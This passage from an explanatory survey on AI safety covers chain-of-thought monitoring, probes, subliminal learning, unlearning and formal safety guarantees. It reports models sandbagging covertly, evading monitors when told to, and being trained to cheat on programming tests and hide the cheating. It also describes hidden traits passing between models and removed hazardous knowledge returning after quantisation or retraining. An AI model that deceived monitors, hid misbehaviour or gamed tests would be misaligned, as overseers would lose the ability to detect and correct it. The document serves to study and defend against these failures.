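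### Measuring monitorability

Guan and colleagues published their first set of monitorability tests in December 2025. The main score multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it clears, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the good cases.

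In an early result, a measurement error made a monitor seem to get worse at detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during a training run, as if the model were learning to hide it. The model attempted each problem 30 times with a prompt meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, and the test kept every problem on which the prompt seemed to have an effect. Even if the prompt does nothing, chance will produce an apparent effect on about half of the problems. Late in training the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the score penalized the monitor for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. Guan and colleagues now use some of the attempts to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. This leaves too few problems late in training to report a score.

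In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model had more control over what it wrote.

Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing anything. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no chain of thought, Sol could solve half of the mathematics problems that take a human 3.6 minutes, and Astra half of those that take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. But *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent test on a wider range of tasks, put Astra's figure at probably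 15 to 40 minutes. The median forecast that the same team had made earlier was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. If models can do half an hour of human work without writing, far fewer dangerous tasks need written reasoning.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the company's monitors missed much more than they had with Sol, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. But on side tasks chosen because they required written reasoning, a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions detected the side task every time. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument, at least for long calculations. OpenAI also stresses that Astra was following instructions in the evasion tests, and that its other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on LessWrong,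 replies that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour itself comes from reading its chain of thought.

The cause of the decline is in dispute. OpenAI attributes it to greater general ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for ability alone to explain, and notes that Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, which sends numbers through the same layers more than once. This lets a model complete a longer chain of steps before it writes a token, although OpenAI believes the effect in Astra is minimal. The published results don't show which explanation is right. The answer matters because a developer can choose a different architecture but is unlikely to give up greater ability.

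Anwar and colleagues tried to restore monitorability through training. Their method rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. Suppose the model assigns its output a probability of 0.9 given the reasoning it actually wrote, but an average of 0.3 given the chains of thought from several attempts at the same problem. The reasoning evidently carries information about the output, so it is rewarded. If both figures were 0.3, it would get no reward. No monitor is used in the training, so the model does not directly learn how to satisfy one.

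They applied this to a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that a monitor detected rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. When they rewarded longer reasoning instead, detection rose to only 3.9%.

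### Causal abstraction

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes. But activations are long lists of numbers, so researchers need a way to connect them with ideas such as "the model is planning to deceive". Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues develop in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), describes when such a connection is justified. It requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the steps of a simpler algorithm, much as an interpretation function maps a processor's states to a program's. The algorithm describes the network if changing one of the network's states has the same effect as making the matching change in the algorithm.

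Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, this algorithm would get an intermediate sum of 3 and answer 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it would get an intermediate sum of 9. The researcher finds activations that seem to hold the intermediate sum, copies them from the second run into the first, and lets the network finish. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers repeat the swap many times with different inputs and report how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

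This is better evidence than a correlation, because it tests whether the network uses the activations. But its strength depends on which mappings the researcher allows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak conditions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The conditions are that the algorithm and network agree on their ordinary outputs and that different inputs produce different activations.

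The second condition explains much of the result. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, the activations contain all the information in the input. A powerful enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's intermediate steps from them, so the match is due more to the mapping than to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. They used the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a flexible mapping, even language models with random, untrained weights matched an algorithm for this task in 100% of swaps.

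Allowing only linear mappings, which add up the activations with fixed weights, prevents this result. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways. A researcher must choose between a restricted mapping that may miss something real and a flexible one that may find something that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance these risks.

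### What this means for probes

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts something about a model from its activations. Anwar and colleagues tested how well a linear probe and two language models could predict, from the beginning of a 7-billion-weight model's chain of thought, whether the rest would be safe. The language models read the question and the text so far, while the probe used the model's activations at that point. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe cases and on unsafe cases, so guessing scores 50%.

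| Test questions | GPT-4.1-nano, reading text | Qwen3.5-35B, reading text | Linear probe, reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe did best on all three sets, perhaps partly because probes learn from labelled examples. None of these results would justify using a probe as the only safeguard, though predicting a reply before the model has finished reasoning is harder than judging a complete one.

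Results like these are compatible with the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, because a probe that predicts unsafe replies on new examples is useful whatever algorithm the network follows. But the theorem does undermine the stronger claim that a successful probe must have found where the model represents its intentions. Suppose a developer trains a complex probe on true and false statements and calls it a lie detector. The probe might learn to recognise false statements from their content. It would then flag honest mistakes and miss true statements meant to mislead, even though it had scored well in testing.

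The developer can check for this by fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the network. An untrained network has no intentions, so if the probe does equally well there, it must be computing the answer from the input. The developer can also change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which gives further evidence as long as the mapping is simple.

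A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form or in a different linear representation. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They isolated an internal representation of this general misalignment, which a monitor could look for. But they also found a separate linear representation in models that misbehave only in the narrow area, so a probe for one might miss the other. A probe also needs rechecking whenever the weights change, including after quantisation, because the activations change too.

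### Subliminal learning

Developers filter training data to remove what they don't want a model to learn, such as dangerous knowledge and bad behaviour. Most filters check one example at a time. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from examples that have no visible relation to it, and called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design before testing it further:

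1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in the same Qwen model. In their strongest result for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. This happened only when the questions used the same system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as the training data. With a different system prompt, the figure was 0.9%, so a developer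 who tested the student only with that prompt would have thought it unaffected.

A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found misaligned behaviour can also pass between models this way.

### The theorem and the shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. For the usual squared measure of error, the argument is short. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each weight affects each output. If the student takes one small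 training step towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

> Δ = η JᵀJδ,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's change gives

> Δ · δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If δ came from a small training step that strengthened the trait, imitating the teacher will strengthen the trait in the student or leave it about the same.

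A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the trait grows with the sum of the weights, and the teacher's training has raised both slightly. The numbers the model writes depend only on the first weight. A student that learns to write the same numbers will raise its first weight, which also strengthens the trait. In a model that started from different weights, the same numbers might depend on a weight that has nothing to do with the trait.

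The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* reports evidence that the effect lasts through longer training, but in small networks that classify handwritten digits. The theorem also doesn't show that a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports some transfer without a shared starting point.

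Tang and colleagues trained many student models on numbers written by teacher models that preferred a certain animal. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without that preference. The table shows how many students chose the animal with a higher probability than every control, and how much higher a student's probability typically was than its matching control's. The first four rows are for small models from the Pythia family.

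| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

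Transfer exceeds chance in every row, but the effect is far larger when teacher and student are the same model. A shared base is therefore the main risk factor, though not a strict requirement. Shared bases are common because developers often train a new version of a model on text from an earlier one.

Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a fragile result of LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to the weights, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a smaller model. The conditions for subliminal learning are evidently narrow in some models, but nobody has yet identified them well enough for a developer to rule it out.

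### What a data filter can check

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. They built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%.

So at least part of the signal is a property of the whole dataset. You can't tell from a single list of numbers that the teacher used some numbers slightly too often, just as you can't tell from a single run whether a system leaks a secret. A filter that checks examples one by one can't detect this, even if it classifies each one correctly. A statistical comparison with data from an ordinary model could reveal the difference in frequencies, but not which trait, if any, that difference would produce.

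Altering the data may help, since *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the model, because drawing numbers at random removes their order as thoroughly as shuffling does. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered ordinary prose, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

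Another approach is to monitor the student instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that the trait corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that removing this direction from the teacher while it generated the data prevented the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tracks how far the student moves along such a direction during training and uses this to limit the transfer, in a setting where cleaning up the text had not been enough. This requires the developer to know which trait to look for. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student can also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the original trait alone would miss.

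Harmful data can also get past a filter without subliminal learning. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What a detection rate can support

Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 harmful runs in a test and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If people then run the model a million times and 100 of those runs are harmful, the monitor should flag about 95 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless runs. If reviewers have time to read only 1,000 of the flagged runs, chosen at random, they will find about nine harmful ones, so the monitor and reviewers together catch about 9% of harmful runs even though the monitor's detection rate is 95%.

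Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the operator can easily discard a suspicious action and have the model try again. A safety argument therefore has to describe both how often the monitor flags actions and what happens after it does.

Overall scores can also mislead when harmful cases are rare. In one version of the experiment by Anwar and colleagues, only 3.7% of the model's replies were unsafe. The probe scored 94.6% on a measure of how well it identified safe replies, but its balanced accuracy was 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

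Even with enough reviewers, the 95% applies only to harmful runs like those in the test. With 100 test cases, the true rate for such runs could plausibly be about 89% to 98%. The rate for other kinds of harm is unknown. The developer can't correct the figure from experience, because nobody counts the incidents that every safeguard missed. The figure may also be wrong if the model writes or acts differently when it recognises a test.

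Adding a second monitor helps less than multiplying the two miss rates would imply. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful runs will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both miss whatever it leaves out. A monitor that reads reasoning and one that reads actions are more likely to make different mistakes, but the developer has to measure how often both miss the same run.

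A measured detection rate can thus support a claim about familiar kinds of harm from a model that isn't trying to avoid detection. Broader claims need other evidence. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rated several leading models' reasoning as highly monitorable, but they describe the ratings as a complement to tests against deliberately evasive models. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers need to show that a model can't cause a catastrophe without using its chain of thought.

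The measurements of Astra make this much harder to establish than it was for Sol. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says that the company has invested heavily in reading chains of thought but is preparing for the possibility that they stop being monitorable.

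## Unlearning: gone from the answers or gone from the weights

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. If dangerous knowledge is gone from the model, the developer has less need to monitor for it. Developers try unlearning on hazardous biology, private records and copyrighted books because retraining a large model without the unwanted material usually costs too much.

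Someone who says that a model has unlearned something may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model no longer says it | One reply that contains the information |
| Nobody can recover it from the weights | One method that gets it back |
| The weights have the distribution they would have if training had never used the data | A detectable difference between models that unlearned the data and models trained without it |
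| Training never used the data | Evidence that it did |

The top two rows are about information, and the bottom two are about particular data. Suppose a phone number appears in a forum post and in a public directory. If a developer deletes the post and retrains the model from scratch, the new training run never uses the post, and the weights have the right distribution. But the model can still learn the number from the directory and give it to anyone who asks.

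A model's answers can also omit a fact that its weights still store, so the fact's absence from the answers is weaker evidence of removal than a failed attempt to recover it. A model that was trained on some data could in principle end up with the same distribution of weights as one that never was, despite their different training histories.

### What a certificate of unlearning says

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the claim about distributions a precise form. They compare two procedures. One trains a model on a dataset and then removes the influence of an example x. The other trains on the same dataset without x. Both can involve randomness, so each has some probability of producing a model in any given set T. The removal is certified if, for every dataset, every x and every T,

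> P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits the factor by which the probabilities can differ, and δ allows a small probability that this limit fails. For example, let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.0001. If retraining gives a model in T 10% of the time, unlearning must do so between about 9.0% and 11.1% of the time.

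Guo and colleagues mostly used a looser guarantee, ε = 1, in their experiments. If an investigator starts with even odds on which procedure produced a model, inspecting the weights can make them at most about 73% sure, ignoring δ.

A simpler requirement, that the unlearned weights be close to the retrained ones, can leave information behind. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects only its own weight, and that weight is exactly zero if the example is absent. An unlearning method might shrink the weight to 0.001, which is close to zero but still reveals that the example was in the training data.

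Guo and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models trained with a convex loss (a bowl-shaped error measure) and a penalty on large weights. Such a model has only one best set of weights. The method estimates what those weights would be without x, updates the model to match in a single step, and uses random noise added during training to hide the remaining error. In least-squares regression the step is exact, so ε is zero and no noise is needed.

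This proof doesn't cover neural networks, because training them has no single best solution. Guo and colleagues could still certify removal from a linear final layer on top of a network trained on public data, which nobody would ask them to remove. They could also use a network trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. In a test on photographs of scenes, removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the final layer took 124 seconds. The model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but supporting them reduced its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%.

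*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites later work on certified unlearning for neural networks. The methods researchers usually apply to large language models have no such certificate.

### Why the final weights cannot settle it

A certificate describes a procedure, so a regulator who receives only the finished weights can't check it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) identified a more basic obstacle in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*: different training data can lead to the same weights.

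Each small step of training averages the effects of a batch of examples. Suppose the two examples in one batch would change a weight by +3 and −1, while those in another would change it by +2 and 0. Both batches average +1, so the weight ends up the same. A real model has far more weights to match at once, but Thudi and colleagues proved that closely matching batches exist under fairly realistic assumptions, and they found some for standard models and datasets.

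Training with or without a person's record can produce the same weights, so inspecting them can't establish whether the record was used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can support only the claim that it ran a particular unlearning procedure. They also conclude that outsiders must be able to audit this claim. Even when a method is certified, the company still needs evidence that it used the method.

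They also argued that a training log, which lists the data and the weights at each step, would not be enough, because a dishonest company could replace some entries with other data that has nearly the same effect. Later work suggests this is harder than it seemed. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the small rounding differences that arise when someone repeats a training step. The errors in existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier with a strict enough tolerance would notice them.

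Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that suitable replacement data is extremely rare. For a broad class of models, their bound on how much of it exists shrinks in proportion to

> t^((d − r)/2),

where t is the verifier's tolerance, d is the number of values in each example, and r counts the directions in which an example can change with little effect on training. If d − r is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter makes the bound ten billion times smaller.

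Rarity alone is weak protection against a company that deliberately searches for such data. Dixit and colleagues expect the replacements to look unnatural enough for statistical tests to detect, and the defence depends on that. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof of the unlearning process, with countermeasures against two published ways of forging it. All this work makes the process easier to audit, but it doesn't help someone who has only the final weights.

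### Knowledge that came back at 4 bits

Extracting supposedly unlearned knowledge from a model shows that the knowledge is still in its weights, although nobody can prove from the weights that a developer never used some data. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered such knowledge just by storing unlearned models at lower numerical precision.

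Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods, mainly on a benchmark called MUSE. It uses models with 7 billion weights, given extra training on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, which the unlearning method then tries to remove. Three of the methods were based on gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. The other three used negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the unwanted text as an example of a bad answer. Four of the six also tried to protect the model's other knowledge. On average, models treated with those four retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

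The table shows how closely the models reproduced the text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with a limit on changes to other predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
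| NPO, with a limit on changes to other predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

The first gradient ascent method held up fairly well here, but its score on questions about the novels rose from 2.9 to 33.7. Gradient ascent with no protection for other knowledge still scored zero at 4 bits, but it also scored zero on questions about the material it was supposed to keep. Two 4-bit methods more sophisticated than simple rounding gave much the same results.

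The percentages overstate how much knowledge came back, because a model that never trained on the novels can answer some questions about them. At 4 bits, such a model scored 24.1 on these questions, while the original scored 36.8. The model unlearned by gradient ascent with a limit on changes to its other predictions scored 34.6, so it had still recovered most of the difference.

Quantisation adds no information about Harry Potter to a model, so any knowledge that came back afterwards must already have been in the full-precision weights, even though it had seemed to be gone.

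Rounding weights to 4 bits can undo unlearning by erasing small weight changes. Suppose a 4-bit format rounds weights to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. If this happens to most weights, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is almost the same as a 4-bit copy of the original. With 8 bits, the rounding step is 16 times smaller, or 0.00625. The two weights become 0.51875 and 0.5375, which preserves most of the change.

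A change smaller than the rounding step can also survive if it crosses a rounding boundary. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.54 to 0.56 goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after rounding. A change of this size crosses a boundary about one time in five.

Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found in *QUAIL* that unlearning changed the weights of a Llama 2 model by an average of 0.00003, far less than the 4-bit rounding step of about 0.27 for the model as a whole. When they set the step separately for each block of weights, 99.94% of the unlearned model's weights matched the original's after 4-bit rounding. At 8 bits, 99.00% still matched, although Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting mostly survived at 8 bits. A small share of differing weights can evidently preserve the forgetting, so that share is only a rough guide to how much knowledge will return.

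Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues tried larger changes, confined to the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted text. For gradient ascent with a limit on changes to other predictions, this reduced the 4-bit model's score for reproducing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4. But the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

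### Newer methods that survive rounding

The 83% figure describes an older generation of unlearning methods, and several from 2026 do better. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the layers that contribute most to storing facts, then train part of those layers to move the activations for the unwanted topic away from their original values. During training, they filter out changes that would disturb other knowledge.

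KUDA was tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The goal is a score near 25%, which is what guessing would get. General knowledge was measured with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

| Model and test | Before unlearning | After, at 16 bits | After, at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, hazardous knowledge | 51.6% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
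| Zephyr 7B, general knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hazardous knowledge | 48.8% | 26.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 63.3% | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, hazardous knowledge | 56.5% | 27.1% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, general knowledge | 73.0% | 68.9% | 65.1% |

On the Harry Potter test, quantising a model treated with KUDA to 4 bits raised its score for reproducing the novels only from 0.05 to 1.6. Its score on the knowledge it was meant to keep fell from 62.0 to 48.0, but quantisation probably explains most of that, since Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the original model's score from 66.9 to 50.5. KUDA also needs little compute. Ten passes through the data took between one and just over two hours on two graphics chips, plus two to three hours for a one-time analysis of each model.

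QUAIL is less convincing. It trains the unlearned model's outputs on unwanted text to differ from the original's by a set margin, in the hope that this will push the weights across rounding boundaries. Mishra and Mehreen say that it preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their results on news articles don't support this. On questions about the articles to forget, the ordinary method scored 49.5 at 4 bits, and QUAIL scored between 47.4 and 53.1 across ten settings. The original model scored 54.4. A likely weakness is that many tiny changes to the weights can add up to a large change in the output, so the margin doesn't guarantee that any particular weight crosses a boundary.

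*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose score for reproducing the novels stayed at about 0.9 after 4-bit quantisation, while the score of an older method, SimNPO, rose from 0 to 71.3. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses LoRA to confine unlearning to a small addition to the weights. With one version of NPO, this raised the 4-bit model's score from 50.2 to 58.1 on knowledge it was meant to keep.

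*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) designs the unlearning and the quantisation together. This should suit a company that quantises its own models, but it may help less if others download the weights and quantise them differently.

### What further training brings back

If unlearning survives rounding, that rules out only one way of recovering the knowledge. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested another in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They divided the facts a model was supposed to have unlearned into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second group from the first. They then trained the model on the first group and tested it on the second.

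After models had unlearned facts from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, retraining them on some of those facts restored 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on the others. The retraining data contained no clues to these other facts, so the information must still have been in the weights.

Information learned in a later, smaller round of training seemed easier to remove. Benchmarks that add material this way and then unlearn it, as MUSE does, may therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. KUDA's results on WMDP are more relevant in this respect. But Fang and colleagues tested its robustness against quantisation, prompts that emphasise key words, and attempts to tell whether a text was in the training data. None of these tests involved further training, so they don't show whether KUDA would pass a test like Deeb and Roger's.

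In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted information, which is a nearly ideal target for unlearning. A little further training still brought the old ability back. A model can thus learn to behave as if it never had an ability while keeping most of what it needs to use it.

### Keeping the knowledge out

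One answer is to filter the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats and then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

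Filtering takes few resources only if developers do it before training. If they discover a problem afterwards, they must train the model again. Filters also miss some material, and a model can learn a filtered fact from other text that implies it. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

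Lee and colleagues offer a way to repair an existing model with less computation. They first apply ordinary unlearning, then train a new student model on the unlearned model's outputs. A student that starts from random weights learns the behaviour in those outputs but mostly does not acquire the hidden ability. To save computation, they start the student from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights partly scrambled by noise. More noise makes the unlearning more robust but requires more training to repair the damage.

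At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Those results come from small language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. For a leading model, even 60% of the computation for retraining would be very expensive compared with a few hours of KUDA.

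No method can stop someone with enough data and computing power from teaching a model a new subject. A sensible standard for claiming that nobody can recover an unlearned subject is therefore that recovering it should take about as much work as teaching it to a similar model that never knew it. Filtering training data comes closest to this standard by design, and distillation has come close in small experiments.

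### Which claim is enough

Laws and policies often ask for something that unlearning doesn't provide. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), Cooper and colleagues argue that removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs are different goals, and that neither guarantees the other. A developer could delete every picture of Spider-Man from the training data, and the model might still draw something very similar when asked for a man in a red and blue suit. If the pictures stayed in the training data, an output filter could block images of Spider-Man, but the model would still contain what it had learned. They also point out that harm depends on how people use an output, which a change to the model can't control.

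When users can reach a model only through an interface, it can be enough to stop the model from producing the unwanted content. Users never handle the weights, and the operator can block new ways of eliciting the content as they appear. This works only if the operator tests the exact copy it serves, keeps the weights secure and doesn't let customers train the model themselves.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, stronger assurance is needed that recovering the removed knowledge is about as hard as teaching it afresh, because anyone can quantise or retrain the weights and the developer can't recall copies. Refusals and low benchmark scores are poor evidence that recovery is this hard. Filtering the pretraining data currently offers better evidence, if the developer has also tried hard to train the knowledge back in.

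A person who asks a company to erase their record may care less about what the model can output than about whether the record still affects the model. Certified removal fits this request, along with an audit showing that the company carried it out. For a large language model, the company will usually have to retrain or admit that it can't give that guarantee. If an author objects that a company trained on their book without permission, unlearning may limit further harm, but no later change to the weights can undo the fact that the company used the book.

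## Proposals to guarantee a whole AI system

Unlearning, monitoring and isolation each support a claim about one part of an AI system. Some researchers want a guarantee about the whole system's effects on the world, for example that it will never cause a blackout. To prove that, they would need to describe the AI, the power grid and the people who use the grid mathematically. People already disagreed in the 1980s about whether a proof can cover that much.

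### An older dispute about proof

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland signalled a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Brian Cantwell Smith opened his 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness" with this false alarm. He argued that every program relies on a model of its subject that leaves out most of the world. A proof can show that the program fits a specification written in the model's terms, but there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. If the radar software's specification treated any large echo as a missile, proving that the software met it would not have prevented the alarm.

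James Fetzer's "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988) made a slightly different distinction. Logic can settle what follows from an algorithm's definition, but what a physical computer does when it runs the algorithm is a matter of cause and effect, which people can learn about only through observation. Computer scientists wrote angry letters about the paper, and some objected that nobody in the field had ever claimed otherwise.

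The usual reply is that all engineering works this way. Structural engineers calculate with idealised steel, then rely on tests of real steel and generous safety margins to cover the difference. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Smith and Fetzer's point is therefore compatible with very safe bridges, but it means that the step from model to world needs evidence of another kind, such as tests. That evidence is harder to get for AI because a capable AI system, unlike wind or rust, might search for weak points in its safeguards.

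Almost the same dispute has arisen over AI. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro asked colleagues which topics he should clarify. Jobst Heitzig replied that one can only prove things about a formal model, and that because every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what the apparent guarantee guarantees.

### World model, specification and verifier

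Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components, and each can be weaker or stronger.

| Component | What it must deliver | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predictions of what the AI's outputs would do to the world, in enough detail to express the specification | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics |
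| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A complete account of what people want in every situation |
| Verifier | A quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than certainty, provided that the true probability cannot be higher than the limit if the world model is right. The world model can list a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, but the verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of it.

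Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system is safe in the model for n steps. The real system is then safe for all n steps with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

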